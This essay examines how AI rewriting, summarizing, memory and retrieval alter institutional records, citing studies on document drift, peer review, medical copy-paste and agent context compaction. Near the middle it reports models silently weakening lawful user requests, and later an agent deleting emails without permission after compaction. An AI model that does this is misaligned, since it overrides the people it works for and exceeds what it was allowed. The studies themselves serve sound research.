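Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a similar gap at earlier ICLR conferences. Reviews with signs of AI use scored papers 0.25 points higher if a person had written the paper and 0.63 points higher if the paper itself showed signs of AI use. Papers with signs of AI use were weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, which could explain the larger gap without favoritism.

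They also had a model write complete reviews, which removes the reviewer's choice. The model's scores were so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad ones. Real reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the model. Selection therefore can't explain the model's own leniency, and people who use the model seem to correct for much of it.

The only randomized test comes from ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. Kim and colleagues barred some reviewers from using language models at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 percent. The looser policy made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

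This suggests that limited help doesn't inflate scores, and makes selection a more plausible explanation for at least part of the ICLR gap. But the experiment is a weak test of letting a model write the review, because both policies forbade that. Compliance was also poor. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and detection software classed only 52 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 percent under the looser policy. If AI use added 0.3 points to a review and the two conferences' scales were comparable, a 15-percentage-point difference in use would raise the average by only about 0.05. The experiment rules out a large effect of permission, but it doesn't rule out a small effect of AI-written reviews.

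### Standard wording and local choices

A city with no lawyer on staff may be better off with a Title VI policy drafted by AI than with one it writes itself. The federal law is the same everywhere, so original wording would mostly create risk. A standard draft is also likely to include things an inexperienced writer would forget, such as how to file a complaint. Familiar wording helps courts and auditors too, since they can use earlier cases to interpret it.

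Institutions can already get these benefits from model ordinances, which experts or associations publish for cities to adapt. When Statesboro, another Georgia city, wanted to replace its massage parlor ordinance from the 1990s, its staff and lawyers began by reviewing such models, Grice Connect reports. They planned to bring recommendations to the council and invite people in the profession to comment. The wording might end up as standard as anything from ChatGPT, but the council would know where it came from and could reject parts of it.

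A prompt can also contain a decision that someone has made. In 2023, Porto Alegre in Brazil passed what appears to be the country's first law written entirely by AI. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Councilman Ramiro Rosário submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged and without telling his colleagues. But in his prompt, which the South China Morning Post quotes, he specified that the water department could not charge owners for replacing stolen meters. His colleagues didn't know ChatGPT had written the law, but they could see and vote on its main point, which Rosário had decided himself. In contrast, the only decision in Kingsland's Title VI prompt was to have a policy.

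Uniformity does harm when a clause depends on local facts, such as whether an industrial zone exists, or on a choice that voters could reasonably dispute, such as the minimum distance between a data center and the nearest house. Kingsland adopted a 500-foot minimum without the debate that DeKalb went on having about that distance. Williams (2026), in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*, reports that a later DeKalb draft raised the minimum from 500 feet to 750, and that the commission unanimously voted that draft down in June.

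Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that some officials don't check a model's output or adapt it to their community. If many towns do this with the same few models, their rules could converge even if no town copied another. This is plausible, given that three different models moved the student essays in the same direction. To test it, researchers would need to collect many towns' policies on one subject, from before and after the towns began using AI, and check whether the deadlines, fees and exceptions had become more alike. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because towns that used the same template ordinance would have had similar wording before AI.

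## What happens when records are rewritten repeatedly

Staff soon rewrite most policies to update them, shorten them for a website or fit them to a new template, and they treat old minutes and case notes in much the same way. A language model doing this work usually starts from the latest version, including any errors in it. Those errors may stay the same size, cancel out or grow. All the experiments on this were done in laboratories, and some involve far more rewrites than a text would get in an office.

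### The arithmetic of accumulation

Suppose an auditor scores how confident a text sounds on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and a model then rewrites the text *n* times. Each rewrite changes the score by *m* on average, and individual rewrites vary around that average with a typical spread (the standard deviation) of *s*. If every rewrite behaves in the same way and independently of the others, then

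expected shift = *nm*

random spread = *s*√*n*

The expected shift grows faster than the spread because the average changes all go in the same direction, while the random ones partly cancel out. Four times as many rewrites produce four times the expected shift but only twice the spread. The table uses *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.2, and its last column assumes that the random changes follow a bell curve.

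| Rewrites | Expected shift | Random spread | Chance that the text now sounds more confident than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 98% |

The two quantities are equal when *n* = (*s*/*m*)², which here is 16. Before that point, luck affects any one document more than bias does.

Averaging across an archive reveals the bias much sooner. If the model rewrites 1,600 records once each, the random part of the average change shrinks to *s*/√1,600, or 0.005, while the average shift is still 0.05. The bias is then ten times as large as the remaining random error, even though the change in any single file is only slightly more likely to go up than down.

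Real rewriting differs from this arithmetic. A model can delete the "may" from Reid's sentence only once, so the average shift may shrink as the text loses its hedges. The errors may also be rare but very large, in which case a typical spread of 0.2 describes hardly any actual rewrites.

### Fifty-two kinds of document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated editing. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and Python code. The test starts with 310 real documents from the internet, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words).

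Testers would normally need a correct answer for every edit, which is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. The researchers compare the restored ledger with the original, then start the next pair of edits from the restored version, errors included. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

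Software scores each restored document on its content and ignores harmless differences in form. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

All 19 models damaged the documents, which had lost about half their content on average after 20 interactions. The table shows six of the models, and its last column shows what each score would have been if every round trip had done proportionally as much damage as the first.

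| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | under 1 |

Gemini kept 96.8 percent in the first round trip. At a constant rate, it would have kept about 72 percent after ten, but it finished at 80.9 percent, and the other five models also did better than a constant rate implies. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a buyer can learn little from one trial edit about how a tool will perform over years of revisions.

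Part of the slowdown comes from averaging over different documents. If half of them lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4 percent per round trip, the average loss in the first round would be 3.2 percent, the same as Gemini's. After ten rounds the average score would be about 76, compared with 72 if every document lost 3.2 percent per round trip, because half the documents would still be intact. DELEGATE-52 has a similar mixture, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python almost without loss.

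Repetition probably explains more of it. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later rounds reused some of them. In a separate experiment on 50 of the domains, Laban and colleagues had models repeat a single pair of edits ten times. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of about 87, compared with 67 when the edits varied. A model that repeats one task can settle into a stable cycle, while each new kind of edit brings new kinds of error. A council that reformats its shelter policy the same way every January therefore probably takes less risk than one that shortens the policy, then reorganizes it, then merges it with another.

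In longer runs of 100 interactions, the losses slowed, but none of the four models leveled off. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 interactions and 58.7 after 100.

### A few large errors

Individual documents rarely declined as steadily as the average scores. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused more than 80 percent of the total loss for every model. After 20 interactions, 55 percent of GPT-5.4's runs and 38 percent of Gemini's had at least one, so most of Gemini's documents never lost that much in a single round. In a typical damaged run, the document came through several rounds almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one round.

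Drift is change in a particular direction, but the DELEGATE-52 score measures only how far a document is from the original. A ledger that lost its travel expenses could score about the same as one that listed them twice. The scoring software might also miss a change from "may" to "will", because it mostly checks structured facts. The test is therefore good evidence that repeated editing can cause sudden loss, but weak evidence about gradual changes in certainty or tone.

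Large errors can be hard to see. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, 70 to 73 percent of the damage was missing content, which leaves a noticeably shorter document. For the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content accounted for only 22 to 27 percent. The rest was content that was present but wrong, so a clerk who checked only that every section of a policy was there could miss most of the damage.

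The results also suggest that long prose records are most at risk. Models did worse on ordinary prose than on code or repetitive data, and worse when splitting, merging or sorting a whole document than when making small local changes. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A page of minutes should therefore degrade much less under repeated editing than a 20-page policy.

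### Microsoft's reply and newer models

Laban, Schnabel and Neville work at Microsoft, which published a clarification because of the attention the paper's title drew. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long tasks with little human checking between steps. The test doesn't measure a model's overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. According to the note, the loss for strong models was 19 to 34 percent after 20 interactions, but less than 1 percent for Python.

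Microsoft also says that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. This is plausible, but its note gives no test results for them. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four scored lower than they did without the tools, with GPT-5.4 dropping about 3 points. Microsoft replies that this simple set-up doesn't represent a well-designed product.

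The biggest limitation for institutional records is that every edit had to be reversible, which rules out summarizing, the way minutes lose most of their content. Half of the interactions also undid the previous one, which office staff seldom ask for. The scores are useful for comparing models and kinds of edit, but a council can't use them to predict how much of a policy will survive 20 revisions.

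The newest models in the test date from March 2026. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's models would probably lose less.

A more capable model may still change a text on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or an HR policy, and counted how often each model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8 percent of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7 percent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 percent, and none exceeded 13.8 percent. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes, they admitted substituting their own judgment in about three-quarters of the cases.

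The study tested only single-step requests, so it doesn't show what happens over many revisions. But if a model weakens a clause because the clause conflicts with the model's values, it may well weaken similar clauses in the same way next time. Such changes would add to *m* rather than *s* in the arithmetic above, so they could build up even if the model almost never makes a copying error.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

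Belem and colleagues looked for drift more directly by having five models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, up to five times in all. As in their tests of single rewrites, an LLM judge compared the certainty of each version with that of the original.

The share of scientific findings that were altered hardly rose after the first paraphrase. But the share of X-ray reports that sounded more confident than the original kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five. The share that sounded less confident stayed roughly flat for every model, so repeated paraphrasing shifted the reports toward greater confidence.

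Noise in the judge's answers doesn't easily explain the rise, because it should affect the first comparison about as much as the fifth. But the rise was slower than a constant rate would produce. If each paraphrase had made a fifth of the still-unchanged sentences sound more confident, 67 percent would have sounded more confident after five paraphrases. Many of the sentences had no hedges to remove, which may explain part of the difference.

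The X-ray reports had 4.8 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, and the scientific findings had 1.5. Belem and colleagues suggest that this gave the models more uncertainty to remove with each paraphrase. A single rewrite can remove all the doubt from a sentence with one "may", but a phrase such as "appears to suggest a possible fracture" can become firmer several times. They haven't shown that this is the cause, but if it is, the most carefully hedged passages in a case file would drift through the most rewrites.

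Claude Haiku's first paraphrase raised certainty in about 20 percent of the X-ray sentences and lowered it in about 9 percent. Counting each rise as +1 and each fall as −1 gives a mean shift of *m* = 0.11 per rewrite and a standard deviation of *s* = 0.53. By this rough calculation, the expected shift would equal the random spread only after about 24 independent rewrites, and hardly any record goes through that many. Chance would usually affect a single record's certainty more than the bias toward certainty would, but across 1,000 records the bias would be obvious after one rewrite.

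The leveling off in the scientific texts is only partly reassuring. It means that later paraphrases altered few additional texts, not that they restored the original certainty. The measure also counts how many texts changed, which gives little information about how much each one changed.

### Translating back and forth

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested the longest chains, using small models to translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story described a bus being fined $50,000. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The number stayed the same while its meaning changed from the value of a car to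 a fine to compensation, so a quick check of the figures would have found only the wrong currency.

To measure the loss, Mohamed and colleagues had a language model split each returned text into single claims and check what share of them the original supported. This catches inventions and distortions but not omissions. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy about four and a half times as fast when translating news stories through Thai as through French. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it was in the model's training data. A council that translates its notices might therefore give speakers of less common languages less accurate versions.

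More complicated chains lost accuracy quickly. When the texts passed through both French and Thai, or through four languages, possibly with a different model at each step, the original supported only 5 to 8 percent of the claims after ten rounds and 4 percent after 100. The losses leveled off only because almost nothing accurate was left. Rephrasing the stories in English caused a steadier loss, which still hadn't clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

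Temperature, the randomness setting, had a large effect. In the French chain, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds at a temperature close to zero and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why. When a model always picks the most likely next word, the same input always produces the same output, so the chain starts repeating once any earlier text recurs. One model rephrasing "We begin with a prologue" changed "begin" to "start", then back, and kept alternating between the two.

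A low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, could stop errors from accumulating and still make the first version worse, because the least random setting also tended to make single rewrites sound more certain. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify details also helped in the translation chains. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and are now old, so their rates of loss are mainly of historical interest.

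### Human retelling and shared expectations

Psychologists studied chains like these long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett describes asking one person to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and later write it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same. The story became shorter as it passed along the chain, and details that seemed strange to his English participants, including the ghosts, tended to disappear or become more familiar. Bartlett relied mainly on examples rather than statistics, but later researchers developed his method further.

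According to *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021), each retelling can be seen as a mix of what a person heard and what they expected to hear. Over many retellings, the text comes to resemble what people expect others to say.

In Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 mathematical model of iterated learning, each learner sees some data, works out what probably produced it, and then produces data for the next learner. They found, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), that if the learners reason by Bayes' rule, the chain converges on the learners' prior, meaning what they believed before they saw any data.

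An example from Eastmere shows how this works. Suppose a chain of clerks passes on one fact, whether the council approved the shelter move outright or on a condition. In truth there was a condition. Each clerk expects 80 percent of approvals to be outright, and each note has a 10 percent chance of giving the next clerk the wrong impression. A clerk who receives a note combines it with that expectation:

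*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

Here *h* is what the council decided, *d* is the note and *p*(*h*) is the prior. If the note mentions a condition, the probability that there was one is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. It is no higher because outright approvals are so common that mistaken notes about them make up a fair share of the notes mentioning a condition. The clerk then has a 69 percent chance of settling on "conditional" and writes the next note accordingly.

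| Hand-offs | Chance of "conditional" if there was a condition | Chance of "conditional" if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

After ten hand-offs, the answer depends almost entirely on what the clerks expected rather than on what the council did. The share of clerks who believe there was a condition then stops changing because it matches their prior. If that share is 20 percent, their notes have exactly the mix that the next clerks expect, and Bayes' rule leads 20 percent of those clerks to the same belief.

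In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, which *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also describes, participants learned a relationship between two quantities from examples and then produced examples for the next person. Within one to four generations, the chains settled on a simple rule in which both quantities rise together, whatever relationship they started with.

### Where the comparison with documents fails

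The speed of convergence depends on how much information gets through at each step. Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, and the learners in later experiments saw only a limited set of examples. A model that edits a policy has the whole text and can copy most of it. If only one note in 1,000 misled Eastmere's clerks, instead of one in ten, the chance of "conditional" would still be about 95 percent after ten hand-offs.

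Iterated learning describes summaries made from other summaries better than it describes light editing, because a tight word limit removes evidence at every step and leaves the next writer to fill the gaps with what usually happens. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a related result from a simple model of language learning, in which chains of learners soon stopped learning anything new if the length of each lesson was fixed.

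The proof also assumes that all the learners share one prior and choose between explanations at random, in proportion to their probability. Researchers have used such chains to reveal language models' priors, as in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). But *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that choose at random from models that decide deterministically, and the guarantee doesn't cover the second group. A real record may also pass through a clerk, a lawyer and two different models, all with different priors. Even one model's tendencies vary with the task, since asking for news style altered certainty more than asking for a paraphrase did.

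Some findings on certainty resemble a pull toward expected wording. Most models made hesitant scientific sentences more confident and some confident ones less so, and certainty then leveled off as the rewriting continued. The X-ray reports kept changing for five rounds and might also level off later, but five rounds are too few to tell. The most helpful comparison would have people and models rewrite the same hedged sentences several times under the same instructions, but nobody has run it.

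### Plateau, continued drift or sudden loss

Change is most likely to level off when one model repeats one task with little randomness, or when the first rewrite has already removed most of what the model tends to change. Versions that have stopped changing may still be far from the source, as they were in the translation chains through Thai.

Drift is more likely to continue when a text has many small features, such as the hedges in a case note, that can all shift in the same direction. It could also continue if a model consistently cuts or weakens a certain kind of clause. When a model reorganizes a long document, sudden loss is the greater danger. If Eastmere merges three shelter policies into one, an eligibility rule that disappears or moves to the wrong section is a bigger concern than a slightly firmer tone.

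Someone who compares a rewritten policy with its original should notice a missing rule, but they would need to compare many documents to detect a small average increase in how certain the wording sounds.

### Starting again from the source

The council could also write each new version from the original source instead of the latest version. In the first example, 16 successive rewrites produced an expected shift of 0.8 with a random spread of 0.8. If the model wrote the sixteenth version directly from the source, the expected shift would be 0.05 and the random spread 0.2, the same as for the first version.

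Starting from the original each time would also stop sudden losses from accumulating. In DELEGATE-52, 6.5 percent of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38 percent had at least one within ten. If each version were made from the original, each would have a risk of roughly 6.5 percent, and severe damage to one couldn't carry over to the next.

Careful drafting later can't restore information that an earlier summary left out unless the drafter has another source. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) uses information theory to prove that, in a chain of learners who pass on compressed knowledge, a new message can't add more to the previous one than the learner gets from fresh observation. If Eastmere's summary omits the fire inspection and the model sees nothing else, no prompt can recover it. The model could guess that there was a condition,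 since such decisions often have one, but readers couldn't tell the guess from a fact.

Going back to the source doesn't remove a bias that affects every first rewrite. An archive of 1,600 summaries, each written directly from its transcript, would still be biased by 0.05. Five separate summaries of one meeting might all leave out Reid's objection, and readers could take their agreement as confirmation that nobody had objected.

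The council will have wanted some of the changes made to a policy since its first version, so a revision should start from the last text the council approved, together with any amendments it has agreed since. Staff don't have to return to the source for every version. If they returned to it after every fourth version, the expected shift in the example would never exceed 0.2, however many versions they made. For minutes and summaries, the source is the recording or transcript, and an institution that has deleted both can only work from the versions it still has.

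## How a summary becomes what an institution remembers

Staff return to a source only if they know it exists and have a reason to open it. Someone who wants to know what the council decided usually reads the first document they find that answers the question, which is often a summary of another document.

Management scholars call the information an institution draws on in this way its organizational memory. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave the classic account in a 1991 article. Quotewise's *James P. Walsh* gives their definition as stored information from an organization's past "that can be brought to bear on present decisions". Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* explains that this information covers both what prompted a decision and how the organization responded. Walsh and Ungson name five places that hold it: people, culture, routine procedures, the structure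 of roles and the physical workplace. Reid's recollection of the bus problem is therefore part of Eastmere's memory, even though the minutes omit it.

Archivists put more weight on reasons. The Society of American Archivists' entry for *corporate memory* includes the stories that explain why an organization made certain decisions. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how such reasons get lost. Someone studies a body of evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only the conclusion, which they called uncertainty absorption. The recipient hasn't seen the evidence and can do little except trust the sender. Large organizations couldn't work without this, since a chief executive doesn't have time to read every fire inspection. But the conclusion gets passed on without the doubts, and whoever writes it gains influence over everyone who relies on it. Rowe, in *AI meeting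 scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, recalls learning years ago that the notes one person shares after a meeting become its "canonical reference".

### One objection, four documents

The table follows Reid's warning about the last bus through four later documents. It assumes that the council deletes its recordings and transcripts after six months and that Reid leaves the council in the second year.

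| Document | What it contains | What could still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary, same day | "Members discussed transport." | The recording, the transcript and everyone who was in the room |
| Briefing for a new director, two months later | "Members considered transport before approving the move." | The same sources, if the director asks for them |
| Policy revision, one year later | "The council provides overnight shelter at Park Road, having considered transport to the site." | Reid and the other members, but no recording or transcript |
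| Search assistant's answer, three years later | "The committee considered transport. The records show no objections." | Nothing in the council's files, though Reid may remember or have an old email |

Each version is a reasonable reading of the one before. "Discussed" leaves the matter open, while "considered" suggests that the committee dealt with it. The last answer matches the files but is wrong about the meeting, because it rests on the assumption that nobody objected if no objection was recorded.

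The main turning point comes at six months, between the briefing and the policy, when the recording is no longer available. Until then, anyone with doubts can play it. Afterwards, a correction depends on someone who was there, and readers can't tell from the policy that the recording is gone.

### How a search assistant chooses documents

An internal search assistant is a chatbot that answers staff questions from the institution's own files. For each question, a program called a retriever picks a few passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. A passage that the retriever doesn't pick usually can't affect the answer.

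Most retrievers rank passages using a keyword index, an embedding index, or both. A keyword index favors passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones, while an embedding index favors passages close to the question in meaning. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a company search system that uses both. Adding an embedding index raised its retrieval score on 500 workplace questions by 28.1 points to 67.8 percent, and then adding a keyword index raised it to 78.3 percent. Embeddings helped most because questions like "what drove the decline" rarely repeat the source's wording.

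That system merges its two rankings with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, a passage *d* that comes in place *r*₁ in one list and *r*₂ in the other gets the score

score(*d*) = 1/(60 + *r*₁) + 1/(60 + *r*₂)

Suppose an Eastmere officer asks, "Were there any concerns about transport to Park Road?" Reid said "bus", not "transport", so the warning might rank second by meaning but fortieth by keywords, for a combined score of 0.026. A passage that ranked seventh in both lists would score 0.030 and come out ahead. If the model receives only five passages, they could easily include the summary, the briefing and the policy but not Reid's words, even though the transcript still exists. The three documents would appear to confirm one another, although the briefing and the policy both derive from the summary.

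Neither ranking accounts for which document is the source of another unless the designers add a rule for it. *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes an assistant that can open a whole document when the search results don't give enough detail. This would help if the model detected that detail was missing, but "Members considered transport" looks like a complete answer.

### Whether retrievers favor summaries and AI-written text

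Two tests suggest that summaries are slightly easier to find than full text. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports a test of 1,000 artificial questions on a set of pages about health conditions. When the system returned the fewest results, it found the right page 51 percent of the time from summaries and 47 percent from full pages. When it returned the most, it found the right page 98 percent of the time from summaries and 94 percent from full pages. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) covers searches of old chat messages. On average, a keyword search put 46.3 percent of the relevant items in its top five when it searched summaries and 42.7 percent when it searched the raw text, a difference well within the margin of error. An index that combined summaries with raw excerpts scored highest, at 58.4 percent.

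These tests measured whether a summary helps locate the right material, not whether it ranks above its source in a search of an archive that contains both. A designer could use the summary to find the meeting and then give the model the transcript. Summaries that are easy to find would then make the transcript more useful.

Tests of ranking preferences are more worrying. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based retrievers often prefer exact word matches, repeated names, short documents and information near the start. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) defines each preference by comparing two documents with the same facts. When several of these preferences combined, retrievers could rank a document without the answer above one that had it. A summary is short and names its subject early, so it would have some of these advantages over a transcript.

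The preference for AI-written text depends on how developers trained the retriever. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions with the same meaning. Five retrievers, trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, each favored the AI versions in all 14 collections, usually by a modest amount. The other eight gave mixed results, and some mostly favored human text. When the researchers trained three of those eight on the same kind of examples, all three shifted toward AI text.

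Huang and colleagues think the training examples cause this preference for AI text. Passages that people have marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, as AI text is, so a retriever can learn to treat smooth prose as a sign of relevance. The preference remained after they lengthened the AI passages, so length doesn't explain it. A council would have to test its own search tool to know whether it ranks AI-drafted minutes above a clerk's.

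Such a preference could be hard to notice from the answers. In a web search experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), AI-written pages made up 67 percent of the available pages but more than 80 percent of those the system retrieved. The accuracy of the answers stayed stable because these pages were of high quality, but retrieving summaries that had left out an objection would do more harm.

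### Copied text in medical records

Errors spread through institutional files long before AI, and medicine has the best measurements. Doctors often start a new note by pasting in parts of an old one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covers 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, an American health system, wrote between 2015 and 2020. A word counted as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1 percent of the text was duplicate, and almost half of the duplicate text came from a different author's note.

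The duplicate share rose from 33.0 percent for notes written in 2015 to 54.2 percent for those from 2020. Some of that rise may be an artifact, because the data start in 2015 and the earliest notes had little previous text to match. But Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found a similar trend in software logs showing which characters an author pasted. In one American intensive care unit, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes grew from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2022.

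Copied text can still be accurate, since much of a patient's history doesn't change, so Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer check the copied parts of 173 notes against test results, orders and medication logs. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86 percent of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as a treatment plan that left out a drug the patient was receiving. Another 58 were outdated statements. One note still said that doctors were stopping a heart drug they had since restarted.

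These outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text and in notes written later in a patient's stay. But the total number of errors didn't rise with the length of the stay, so the study is evidence that outdated statements build up, but not that every kind of error does. It also relied on a single reviewer.

A single mistake can spread through later records. AHRQ PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, a case report on a U.S. government patient safety site, describes a doctor who probably pasted "PE" under a patient's medical history by mistake. Later notes repeated that the patient had once had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, until staff added a correction to the record.

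One summary of a 2013 study seems to have overstated how often copying contributed to diagnostic errors. The study examined 190 errors. According to an article by Kearney-Strouse, copying occurred in 7.4 percent of the notes and contributed to the error in 35.7 percent of that subset, which is 5 of 14 notes, or less than 3 percent of the 190 errors. AHRQ PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* instead reports that reviewers attributed more than 35 percent of the 190 errors to copying. The smaller figure is probably right, because the percentages behind it correspond to whole numbers of notes. Someone seems to have dropped the words "of this subset", which made the problem look about 13 times as large.

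AI scribes could break some of these chains, because they draft from the new conversation instead of the last note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but the study didn't assess whether the notes were accurate. A model that summarizes an old chart, however, could carry an error forward in new words, and a search for identical text, like the one at Penn Medicine, would miss it.

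### AI agents that compress their own notes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when it nears the limit it usually summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, which researchers call compaction. Researchers can compare each summary with the full history, but institutions have often deleted the full records behind their own summaries.

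Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65. The prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints that should persist, but each new summary drew on the previous one, and nothing restated a rule once a summary had omitted it. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

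The researchers also studied 44 real programming sessions, in which the summaries lost 6.2 percent of the users' requirements for what to build but 36.8 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. A council summary that records the move to Park Road but omits the fire inspection has the same fault. Staff could carry out the move from that summary without knowing the condition they had to meet to do it properly.

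When a summary omits an instruction, an AI agent can end up violating it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Across the paper's main tests, which used mostly small models, summaries kept only 17 percent of such instructions. When separate software stored the instructions outside the summary, more than 90 percent survived. A council could similarly keep a register of the conditions attached to its decisions.

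Some agents also store notes for use in later conversations, and these notes can absorb uncertainty much as March and Simon described. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two commercial memory tools casual remarks that someone had been promoted to administrator. Both tools stored every remark as a plain fact. Agents controlling access to a computer system then mostly acted on the claim if it was worded confidently, whether or not it named a source, but usually refused if it contained "probably". Kwon's tests were small and used invented scenarios.

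*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reports that stored notes often keep a claim but lose who made it and with what authority. Labels that recorded the source led agents to act more selectively, but they couldn't restore what the note had left out.

Summaries can also record plans as accomplished facts. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that AI systems had made from long conversations and found that 17–21 percent weren't supported by the earlier conversation. One person hoped to set up a sports academy, but the note said she "is actively building" it. When two models repeatedly rewrote their notes, the share that confused planned, uncertain and completed events rose from 12–16 percent at first to 78–93 percent by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting alone may not explain the whole increase.

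Poor notes can be worse than none. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. Its accuracy fell when it used notes that it kept updating, even though it had written them from correct solutions.

An agent and an institution both lose information when a summary becomes the only source for the next one. But compaction replaces an agent's working history all at once, and an agent has no colleagues who remember the original instruction. It can reread any files it has saved, which is why Salle and colleagues think ordinary performance tests miss much of the damage. An institution has more places to look for what a summary left out, as Walsh and Ungson's list shows. The agents' loss rates are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a council loses information.

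### What can correct the memory

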